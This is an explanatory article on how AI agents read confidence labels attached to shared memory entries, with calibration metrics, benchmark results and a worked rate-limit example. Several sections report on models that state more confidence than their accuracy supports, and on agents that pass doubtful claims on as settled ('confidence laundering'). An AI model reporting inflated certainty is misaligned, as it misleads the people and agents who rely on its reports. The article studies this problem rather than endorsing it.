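# Should agents believe the confidence labels other agents attach to stored memories?

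## What a confidence label on a stored memory is

An AI agent is a software system that plans and acts with little supervision to pursue a goal, usually one that a person has described in ordinary language. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text. Developers connect the model to tools, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among them.

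An agent with memory can save a note during one task and look it up during another, and other agents can often look it up too. Many notes carry a confidence label, which is any statement of how likely the writer thought the note was to be true, such as the number 0.9, the word "probably" or the tag "unverified". An agent that finds the note later must decide how much to trust the label, often without being able to ask the writer.

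### Why agents keep memory stores

A language model works from its context, the text available to it at that moment, and an agent normally loses its context when a session ends. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation of one commercial service, describes this as the default. A memory store is a database or a set of files in which agents save information for later use by themselves or others, and each saved item is an entry. In Anthropic's service, the store looks to the agent like a directory of text documents, where it might keep user preferences, project conventions or a list of earlier mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can share one store among several agents and give some of them read-only access. An agent that relies on an entry may therefore never have seen the work that produced it.

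The survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divides the life of a memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. In formation, the agent turns part of what it has seen or done (tool outputs, half-finished plans, judgements of its own work) into candidate entries. In evolution, the system merges redundant entries, resolves conflicts and throws some material away. In retrieval, an agent facing a new task gets back the entries that seem to bear on it. Hu and colleagues then write the agent's choice of action as

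a = π(o, m, Q)

where o is what the agent currently observes, m is the retrieved memory, Q is the task and π is the agent's way of choosing. The original records do not appear on the right-hand side. Unless the agent goes back to them, the writer's doubts can affect the action only if they survived into m.

Confidence labels are most likely to change during consolidation, when a model extracts, summarises or merges raw records into stored entries. This can happen at the moment of writing or weeks later. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job that runs after the sessions, in which a model reads an existing store and up to 100 past session transcripts. It then produces a new store, merging duplicates and replacing stale or contradicted entries with the latest value. The job leaves the old store unchanged, so a developer can compare the two.

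Some systems also check a new entry before any agent may rely on it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) treats this validation as a separate stage, one that has received little study. Of the 435 works coded in the paper, 87 deal with validation, compared with 269 for retrieval. If nobody has checked an entry, its label may be the only information the reader has about how reliable it is.

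Suppose three agents work on one software project. Agent A looks into an outside web service and stores "the service allows 600 requests a minute, confidence 0.9". Agent B copies that line into a project summary. Agent C reads the summary and configures a job to call the service at that rate. The writing agent is whichever agent created an entry or last rewrote it, so A is the writing agent of the first entry and B is the writing agent of the summary. C is the reading agent. The 0.9 in the summary is still A's estimate, because B has not checked anything. If the real limit is 60, C's job will send ten times as many requests as the service allows.

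A handoff happens when one agent passes a result to another. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes handoffs from ordinary communication because they transfer "operational responsibility" as well as information. For example, C must put some number into the configuration file, whatever doubts A had.

### The forms of a label and who sets it

A number looks like the most exact form of confidence label. Read as a probability, 0.9 means that nine in ten entries labeled 0.9 should be right. A hedge is wording inside the entry that marks the claim as uncertain. It is less exact than a number, since "probably" could mean 0.6 or 0.9. A tag is separate from the claim's wording. The tag "unverified" means only that the claim hasn't been checked, so it can apply to a careful inference or a wild guess.

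Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested several of these forms by having an agent decide whether to grant a user called Alice access to a system. The stored claim appeared as a flat statement ("Alice's clearance is admin"), with "probably", as rumour, and as something recorded but never verified. Other tests left the stored value flat and attached a passive note that nobody had reconciled it. Kwon distinguished all of these from an order not to trust the value, which tells the reader what to do instead of only describing the claim. A flat sentence with no label is also ambiguous, because the writer may have been certain or may never have considered how certain they were.

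The writing agent often sets the label itself. In AMFS, a memory system for agents, it can pass a number along with the entry, and AMFS's *Confidence & Outcomes* gives 0.85 as an example. The default is 1.0, so an agent that doesn't set a number stores its entry at the value a reader would most naturally take for certainty. AMFS then multiplies the number by 1.15 after each critical failure linked to the entry, so that one such failure raises 0.85 to 0.978, and by 0.97 after each success. The number can rise above 1, and a long run of successes pushes it towards zero. Despite its name, it works as a warning signal, and a reader that took it for the probability that the entry is true would trust the entry less after each success.

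Developers can also invent their own scale. The memory product Mem0 has no built-in numeric field for confidence, as Dutt explains in *AI Memory Confidence Score* on the company's website. Dutt's sample code adds one as extra data. A lesson about a flaky software test starts at 0.3 with the status "unconfirmed", and the code raises the number to 0.85 once the same failure appears in two more sessions. The developer chooses both numbers. Anthropic's documentation describes no confidence field for its stores either, so a label there consists of whatever words the agent writes into the file.

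A consolidating model can set a label through its choice of words, without being asked to. Kwon reports that Mem0 took a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion and rewrote it as the flat statement that Alice's clearance is admin. Agent B could do the same to A's entry by writing "rate limit: 600 a minute" and leaving out the 0.9.

Finally, the store's software may apply the label by rule. In one set-up from *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), the model proposes entries and the runtime, the program that runs the agent, labels each one trusted or untrusted. Statements from the user count as trusted. Anything the model writes after reading an outside document in the same session counts as untrusted, and a merged entry takes the lowest trust level of its parts. The advantage is that the model cannot get a better label by arguing for it. But the rule depends only on the channel a claim came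 through, so a correct line from an outside document gets the same label as a false one.

### Relevance, freshness, provenance and permission

A store usually returns other information with an entry. This information, some of which is numbers between 0 and 1, is easy to mistake for confidence. Mubit, another memory product, is a convenient example because it documents its fields separately. The sample record in Mubit's *Retrieval semantics* is a lesson about a failed spreadsheet export: column headers that contain commas need quotation marks.

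| Question about the entry | Field in Mubit's record | Value in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match the query? | score | 0.81 |
| How reliable is it? | knowledge_confidence | 0.74 |
| Has a newer entry replaced it? | is_stale, superseded_by | false, empty |
| Where did it come from? | source, run_id | agent, a numbered support ticket |
| May the reading agent act on it? | no field | none |

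According to Mubit's *Trust, confidence, and staleness*, the store, not the writing agent, computes the 0.74. It uses the outcomes that followed earlier uses of the entry, how widely the lesson applies, whether someone has verified it in live operation, and how recent it is, and it lowers the number if another lesson contradicts the entry. Relevance, reliability and staleness are not fully independent, although the same documentation calls them independent axes, because recency feeds into both score and knowledge_confidence, and a good history of outcomes raises both.

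Relevance is how well an entry matches a query. When C searches for the service's rate limit, A's entry will rank high whether the true figure is 600 or 60. Dutt likewise warns that the score Mem0's search returns measures how well a memory fits the question, and that a memory can fit perfectly and still be false.

Freshness concerns whether an entry still holds. Another Mubit sample, "Acme Corp is on the Starter plan", has a score of 0.77, a knowledge_confidence of 0.31 and a flag marking it as stale, because the customer has changed plans since the entry was stored. Similarly, the web service could cut its limit to 300 the week after A wrote its note, and A's 0.9 would then be useless even though it was fair when A assigned it. Dutt defines memory confidence as certainty that a stored fact is *still* true. A number that the writer sets once and nobody updates cannot measure that, so a reading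 agent needs to know what point in time a label refers to.

Provenance is the record of where an entry came from and any later changes to it. It is evidence about the entry's reliability, while a confidence label is an estimate of that reliability. The provenance records "A read this in the provider's manual" and "A guessed this from an error message" justify very different confidence. A store can hold provenance without a confidence label, or the reverse. Anthropic's service logs which agent and session produced a memory but has no documented confidence field, while A's "confidence 0.9" gives an estimate with no origin.

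Permission to act on a memory is even more distinct from confidence in it. Ding and colleagues call whatever allows a stored item to influence an action "authority", and they separate facts an agent merely holds from facts it is permitted to act on. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) builds a similar separation into the store by sorting claims into five kinds, ordered from least to most binding on the agent's conduct: description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. The rate limit is an attribute of the service. "C may use the whole quota" would be a permission, and C could be certain of the limit but have no right to use all of it, say because other jobs share the account. The read_scopes setting in Mubit's *Shared team memory* controls which types of entry an agent may look at, but not what the agent may do with them.

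### Calibration and discrimination

A label can be good in two ways. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases that prove right. In the notation of Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, with c for the confidence and Y equal to 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, a writer is calibrated if

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every value p that it uses. Of the entries it labels 0.8, 80% are right. This is a property of many labels together. If A's rate limit turns out to be wrong, that alone does not show that A is badly calibrated, since one in ten of its 0.9 entries ought to be wrong.

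Discrimination is how well the labels separate right entries from wrong ones, regardless of how high the labels are on average. Lin and colleagues point out that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. Suppose 70% of a writer's entries are right and it labels every one of them 0.7. The labels are perfectly calibrated, but C can't use them to choose which entries to check.

The Brier score takes account of both qualities. It is the average squared gap between label and outcome:

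BS = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − Yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. For ten entries of which seven are right, a writer that labels everything 0.9 and a writer that labels everything 0.7 score as follows:

- All at 0.9: (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = (0.07 + 2.43) / 10 = 0.25
- All at 0.7: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = (0.63 + 1.47) / 10 = 0.21

Almost all of the penalty in the first line comes from the three confident mistakes. This pattern matters because models often state more confidence than their accuracy supports. A writer that put 0.9 on the seven right entries and 0.2 on the three wrong ones would score 0.019, far better than either of the other two.

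The Brier score has three parts, which show why the writers' scores differ. The first measures miscalibration, and for the writer at 0.9 it is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. The second depends only on how many entries are right, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three writers. The third is subtracted from the sum of the other two. It measures how well the labels separate right entries from wrong ones, and it is zero for any writer that gives every entry the same label. The two writers that do this therefore score 0.25 and 0.21. A writer also does best in expectation by reporting its true confidence. If it believes a claim with probability q and states c, its expected score is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which is lowest when c equals q.

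Researchers commonly measure discrimination alone with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right entry has a higher label than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. A writer that gives 0.99 to every right entry and 0.95 to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated. A reader who knew this pattern could convert the labels into better calibrated ones, but no conversion could separate right entries from wrong ones if the writer labeled every entry 0.7.

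### Four policies for the reading agent

Agent C now has "600 requests a minute, confidence 0.9" in front of it, and can treat the label in any of four ways.

- Accept: C takes the 0.9 at face value and plans as if the entry had a 90% chance of being right.
- Discount: C replaces the 0.9 with a corrected figure based on the writer's track record, for example 0.7 if 70% of A's earlier entries at 0.9 proved right.
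- Recompute: C estimates the entry's reliability afresh from evidence other than A's own label, such as the provider's manual or the results of earlier jobs.
- Ignore: C disregards the 0.9 and handles the entry exactly as it would handle one with no label.

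## How well a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy

Taking an agent's 0.9 confidence label at face value makes sense only if about nine in ten of the claims it labels 0.9 are right when it writes them. Researchers usually test this by giving a model questions with known answers and asking how confident it is in each of its answers. Results differ widely between models and tasks, but the most common error is overconfidence. Many models also state almost as much confidence in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

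### Early results, 2022 to 2023

A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The first encouraging results concerned these probabilities rather than confidence that models expressed in writing. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read off the probability of each letter. In the largest models, these probabilities matched the share of right answers well, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made the match much worse. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer, asked it whether the answer was true, and used the probability of the token "True" as its confidence. This also worked well if the prompt contained some examples. An agent reading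 a stored memory rarely has such probabilities, because a memory store normally holds only the text.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) measured how often GPT-3 solved each type of arithmetic problem, then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples to state that figure as its confidence after each answer. The training problems were additions and subtractions, on which GPT-3's median accuracy was 21%. The skill carried over only in part to other kinds of questions. On a new set of questions with several right answers each, where median accuracy was 65%, the model's stated confidence was off by 16 points on average, compared with 31 for a constant guess based on the training set. On multiplication and division, the model was off by 19 points, compared with only 8.5 for the constant guess.

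By 2023 the most widely used models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer and tends to distort token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared these probabilities with the confidence that models stated when asked. Their main measure was expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, with larger groups counting more. A perfect score is zero. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an error of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for its token probabilities. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, stated confidence was again better but still very poor, with an error of 0.350 compared with 0.445.

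Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) were more pessimistic in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They tested five models on tasks from arithmetic to professional law and found that stated confidence was well above accuracy, mostly falling between 80% and 100% and usually in multiples of 5. The two papers are compatible, since stated confidence can be better calibrated than damaged token probabilities and still be far too high. Xiong and colleagues also found that better prompts could reduce calibration error considerably, but telling right answers from wrong ones remained difficult.

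### ConfidenceBench

The most direct recent comparison of leading models comes from ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*. Their test has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, which they wrote by hand and keep private so that no model can train on them. There are 50 questions in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
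- High-precision mathematics, where one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a given chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- Unknowable questions, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. The prompt asked for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 100 means certainty and 25 means a random guess. If a model refused or gave an unreadable reply, the researchers scored it as a random answer with 25% confidence, because dropping refusals would have inflated the scores of models that refuse hard questions. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

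The main measure is the Brier score, on which lower is better. As a baseline, the paper uses a guesser who picks at random and always states 25%. This guesser is right a quarter of the time, so its expected score is

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

Five of the 15 models did worse than that, although all five were right more than half the time. A random guesser is an odd baseline for them because its outcomes are fairly predictable. It is wrong 75% of the time, while the outcomes of a model that is right 60% of the time are closer to a coin flip. A better comparison is the score each model would have earned by labeling every answer with its own overall accuracy, a. That score is a(1 − a), and the last column below gives it for the human, the five models that did worse than the random guesser and five that did better.

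| Answerer | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with one fixed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
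| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash miss the official baseline, but their labels are still more useful than assuming the model's average accuracy for every answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels are about as useful as that assumption, and those from Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are worse. Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and the high ratings had little relation to whether the answers were correct.

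The Brier score, where lower is better, depends on how often an answerer is right and on how well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.6 first on this score, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model, but the two scores agree to three decimals and vary more than that from run to run. Opus 4.6 matched Gemini's score despite giving 40 more wrong answers per 600. Its stated confidence ranged over the whole scale, and its answers were right more often when its confidence was higher. The difference between accuracy and calibration is even clearer with the human and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were about equally accurate, though the model's Brier score was twice as high.

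Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. Newer models did not always score better than older ones, as Flash-Lite shows. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and their makers have since released successors, so the ranking will become outdated. An agent reading a stored memory would need the figures for the model that wrote it.

### Difficult questions and visible uncertainty

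Overconfidence also depends on how hard the task is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models on six question sets in a preregistered study. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On easy science and reading questions, nearly all the models were underconfident. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. One simple explanation is that confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder or easier.

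Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which asks a model to guess the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and current age. The model then states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real probability. For the one-year range, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%.

The researchers also measured how fast overconfidence grows as questions get harder. A model that guessed well but always stated the same confidence would score about 1. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The six chat models averaged 0.73. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17. Their calibration error was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models.

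### The labels of GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro

The clearest case of labels that carry almost no information comes from a study of debates between agents. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024, answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Before any debate began, each copy answered alone and stated its confidence. That gave 24,500 answers:

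| | Number of answers | Mean stated confidence | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 18,406 | 99.45 | 2.16 |
| Wrong | 6,094 | 97.20 | 6.58 |

The mean confidence label was (18,406 × 99.45 + 6,094 × 97.20) / 24,500 = 98.9. Accuracy was 18,406 / 24,500 = 75.1%, so the labels were almost 24 points too high on average.

A reading agent could subtract those 24 points if it knew about them. The more serious problem is that the average labels on right and wrong answers differ by only 2.25 points. The labels vary by more than that, so the gap is too small to separate the two groups. No label can exceed 100, and the labels on wrong answers averaged 2.80 points below 100, so at most 28% of them could be 10 or more points below it. At least 72% of the wrong answers therefore had labels above 90. If an agent accepted only answers labeled above 90, at least 19% of what it accepted would be wrong,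 compared with 25% if it accepted everything.

If the ± figures are standard deviations, GPT-4o's labels have a Brier score of about 0.24. A fixed label of 0.75, its average accuracy, would score 0.19, and lower is better. A reader would therefore do better to replace each label with that average than to accept it. A low label might still be worth heeding, because the wider spread among wrong answers suggests that the occasional 70 or 80 went mostly to wrong answers, though such labels were too rare to catch many mistakes.

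GPT-4o can state moderate confidence. On LifeEval, its mean confidence was 59.8% and its score was 54.5%. This is probably because LifeEval questions make the uncertainty obvious, since nobody can know when a stranger will die. In MMLU-Pro, the uncertainty lies in the model's own knowledge and reasoning. A's claim about the rate limit resembles an MMLU-Pro answer, because the service has a definite limit and A's note gives no hint that A may have misread it.

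### Hedges as labels

Many notes contain a hedge but no number. People and models may use hedges differently, but that wouldn't matter much if each model used "probably" consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use hedges consistently in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, with 13 models and 11 datasets. They had each model answer the same question several times and took it to be more confident in a sentence if fewer of its other answers contradicted that sentence. They then averaged this internal confidence for each hedge.

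Within one dataset, a hedge's average confidence predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16. With an average from a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it went from 0.11 to 0.26. Different hedges also stood for very similar levels of confidence. Most models ranked their hedges in roughly the same order on every dataset, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn something from the presence of a hedge, but little from the choice between "probably" and "likely". The study also compares hedges with how consistent a model is rather than how often it is right, and a model can make the same mistake every time.

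### Why stated confidence departs from accuracy

Three recent lines of research examine a model's internals or its later behavior to explain why its stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. All three suggest that a model often has better information about its accuracy than its label conveys.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. They had two models of about 3 billion parameters answer factual questions and then rate their confidence. Whenever a model was wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the right one, kept everything else the same, and repeated the rating step. In some cases the model then leaned much less towards high ratings, which means it had favored its own wrong answer over the right one. The researchers traced the inflated ratings in these cases to a small set of components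 in the middle and later layers. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the leaning towards high ratings.

Adjusting ten of these components during the rating step reduced one model's calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111 on a set of factual questions and improved its Brier score. The researchers found components in the same region of a 7-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence for a mechanism that raises stated confidence. It is weaker evidence about discrimination, because both scores can improve when inflated confidence drops towards the model's average accuracy.

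Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the information inside a model about its accuracy with the confidence it states. They studied activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers while it processes text, in three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one model, a weighted sum of these numbers had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model got a question right over 50 attempts, even though the prompt did not mention confidence. A second weighted sum predicted the confidence that the model stated when asked. The two sets of weights, treated as directions in space, were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction).

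This result alone is weaker evidence than it may look, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, and readings along perpendicular directions can still be correlated. An intervention by Miao and Ungar gives stronger support. They read the internal accuracy signal first and then pushed the stated number to match it, which made calibration four to seven times better. They also found that the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned (+0.26 at best) when a model rated its confidence without solving the problem, but opposed (down to −0.63) when it solved the problem and rated itself in one response. An agent that finishes a task and writes "confidence 0.9" in the same output is in the second situation, although nobody has shown that the effect occurs in large models.

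Another account is that stated confidence reflects a model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know", a choice it had not known about when it gave the rating. The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The average difference across all models and tests was 0.16 in AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance. Token probabilities showed no such difference.

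This gap could arise even if the rating is a real but noisy estimate of accuracy, because if a model withholds every answer it rates below some threshold, the rating will predict the choice almost perfectly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could account for. In the four models without extended reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, where the median was 0.49 (0.5 is chance). The argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of the information a model has about its accuracy. That is plausible for these four models, where the probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than the ratings did (0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68). It is less plausible for reasoning models, whose ratings beat the available token probabilities in four of seven comparisons. The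 original gap also appeared in reasoning models, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test.

If Kumaran is right, A's 0.9 roughly measures A's willingness to stand by the claim, which is only loosely related to whether the claim is true. This difference could matter more for agents than for models taking a test, because by the time A writes its note, it may already have built part of its work on the figure of 600 and so be committed to it for reasons unrelated to the evidence, though no one has tested this directly.

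### Prompts and training that do better

Models can give good confidence labels, as the best scores on ConfidenceBench show, and how they are asked makes a difference. Tian and colleagues had models list several possible answers and give a probability for each. When GPT-4 gave four guesses instead of one, its calibration error fell from 0.201 to 0.056 on science questions and from 0.350 to 0.198 on TruthfulQA, though it rose slightly on trivia, where it was already low. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. Another method is to ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence label. Xiong and colleagues found that this better separated right answers from wrong ones, but it requires several calls to the model for every label.

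Training can also help, but it is easy to get wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, while a simple probe of its activations reached up to 0.837 on the same questions. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each training question and trained the model to state a confidence that matched the share that were right. The registered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right. That left almost no training examples of low confidence, and the AUROC fell to 0.509.

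Cacioli then put the discarded questions back, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. This second attempt was not part of the registered plan and needs repeating. Nearly all of the model's labels were either 95% or 5%. Answers labelled 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and answers labelled 5% were right 22.3% of the time. A reader could usefully sort entries by these labels, but would be badly misled by treating them as probabilities. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on the trivia questions by 7.5 points.

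A lack of low labels causes similar trouble in reinforcement learning, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The three reasoning models they examined gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers. One could train such a model with a reward based on the Brier score, which ought to favor honest labels. But a model learns only from what it tries. If πᵢ is the probability that it states the value i, uᵢ the expected reward for doing so and J its average reward, then the push on that value in training is

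πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

When training rewards a model for the confidence it states, a model that states 0.3 in only one of a thousand answers gets at most a thousandth of the possible push towards stating it more often, even when 0.3 would be the right label. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with such a reward, and its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had lowered its confidence overall without learning which answers should get low confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

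Their remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra round of training on examples before reinforcement learning starts. The target label for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that particular answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, the right answers get (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8 and the wrong ones get (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3. The training set contains equally many answers for each target value, so training covers the whole scale. The model learns to label both right and wrong answers but learns its reasoning only from the right ones. In tests on 16 benchmarks with five reinforcement learning methods, CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination and left accuracy about the same. An agent reading a memory can benefit from this training only if it knows that the agent that wrote the memory had it, because the label itself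 doesn't show how the writer was trained.

### From test questions to stored notes

These studies all measure confidence in answers to questions, but a stored note differs from such an answer in ways that could make its confidence label more or less reliable.

In the calibration studies, the prompts asked for a confidence number, explained the scale and often required a fixed reply format. An agent writing a note may volunteer a number, hedge, or leave a default in place, so calibration measured in these studies is weak evidence about labels that nobody requested. Multiple-choice tests also put a floor under accuracy, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a note has no list of options to guess from. A note may also combine several claims under one label, such as a rate limit, the account type it applies to and what happens when a client exceeds it, and one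 of these can be wrong while the others are right.

Agents' notes also often record what an agent has just read in a manual or seen in a tool's output, whereas test questions mostly draw on what a model remembers or can work out. Having a source available may improve calibration. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question, and the predicted probability rose appropriately when they added a relevant source. But models can be poorly calibrated even with a source in front of them. In one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, models saw a short passage, a question and a finished answer, and had to say how likely the answer was to be right. About half of the answers were invented, and the models were overconfident. Agent C is in a similar position because it has to judge a claim that it did not produce.

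Agents also choose what to store, whereas researchers choose the questions in a benchmark. An agent that saves only findings that seem important and settled may be more accurate in its notes than on the benchmark, while one that mostly saves lessons from tasks that went badly may be less accurate. Because overconfidence grows with difficulty, a calibration figure from a benchmark can't simply be applied to an agent's notes, which may be easier or harder. Estimating how well calibrated the notes are requires checking a sample of them against what turned out to be true.

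Finally, unlike an answer key, the rate limit can change after A has written it down. The researchers in all of these experiments also read the label exactly as the model produced it, whereas C reads A's 0.9 only after B has copied it into a summary.

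## How confidence rises as memories are rewritten and passed on

Other models may rewrite a stored claim several times before an agent reads it. Each rewrite can remove signs of doubt, making the claim seem more certain than it did to the agent that first recorded it. Experiments show that this happens often, though with some models and tasks, rewriting weakens claims instead.

### How a doubtful claim becomes a firm one

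Suppose agent A found the rate limit in a forum post. The table follows its note through a series of small edits.

| Change | Resulting text |
|---|---|
| None (A's working record) | A forum post says paid accounts can probably make 600 requests a minute. I'm 0.9 sure I read the post correctly. |
| The hedge disappears | A forum post says paid accounts can make 600 requests a minute. I'm 0.9 sure I read the post correctly. |
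| The source disappears | Paid accounts can make 600 requests a minute. I'm 0.9 sure I read this correctly. |
| The numbers lose what they referred to | The service allows 600 requests a minute, confidence 0.9. |
| Someone summarizes the summary | Rate limit: 600 a minute, confidence 0.9. |

Each edit shortens the text and keeps the figure of 600, so none of them looks like a mistake. One consolidation step could make most of these changes at once, before agent B has seen anything. Agent C then has no sign that the claim was uncertain, and without the source it can't look up the post or consider how far to trust a forum. Even a careful writer of the next summary can't restore the word "probably", because they have only the last line to work from.

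Copying a number exactly doesn't prevent this problem. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "object drift" for cases where a measure of uncertainty about one thing is later read as applying to another. In the table, 0.9 begins as A's confidence in its reading of a post and ends as confidence in the limit itself. Recalibrating the number wouldn't help, because it may have been accurate for the original question. The 600 has drifted too, since it now seems to cover free accounts. The paper also describes "role mismatch", in which a later component uses a number for a stronger purpose than it supports. For example, a score meant for ranking search results might be used to decide whether an agent may act.

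Software can also raise an entry's confidence label without changing the entry's text. The memory system in *ElephantBroker* (2026) runs a maintenance routine during idle periods that increases the confidence of facts agents have recalled and used. If C relies on the rate limit every day, the confidence of the rate limit entry could rise even though nobody has checked it. Frequent use may be a reasonable sign that an entry is useful, but it is evidence that the entry is true only if a false entry would have caused a failure that someone noticed.

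### What a handoff leaves out

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* defines confidence laundering as passing a doubtful decision to the next agent in a form that makes it look settled. The paper attributes the loss of doubt to the format of handoffs. A search tool needs one query and a configuration file needs one number, so even if an agent weighed several candidates, it passes on only the one it chose.

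The argument can be put formally. Let π be the writing agent's probabilities for the possible outputs, and let Φ be the step that selects one of them. The next agent receives

y = Φ(π)

The paper's example is an agent choosing among three search queries, with two possible states of mind:

- π₁ = (0.95, 0.03, 0.02)
- π₂ = (0.36, 0.34, 0.30)

The agent is nearly certain in one case and close to guessing in the other, but it sends the same query in both, so any estimate the next agent computes from the query alone must also be the same. Likewise, C's configuration file contains 600 whether A was almost sure of that figure or only slightly preferred it to 60.

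Missing alternatives can matter even when the information passed on is true. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent has to find where the composer of *The Dark Knight* soundtrack was born. Its search results name both Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard as composers, but it passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. An agent that received this note and checked Zimmer's birthplace would find no error, and the note would give it no reason to ask about a second composer.

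By this argument, the next agent can't recover the writer's doubt from the result alone, but it may still be able to find out whether the result is right. For example, C could read the provider's manual and end up better informed than A was. The lost doubt matters most when checking takes a lot of work or is impossible, or when C needs to decide which of many entries to check first.

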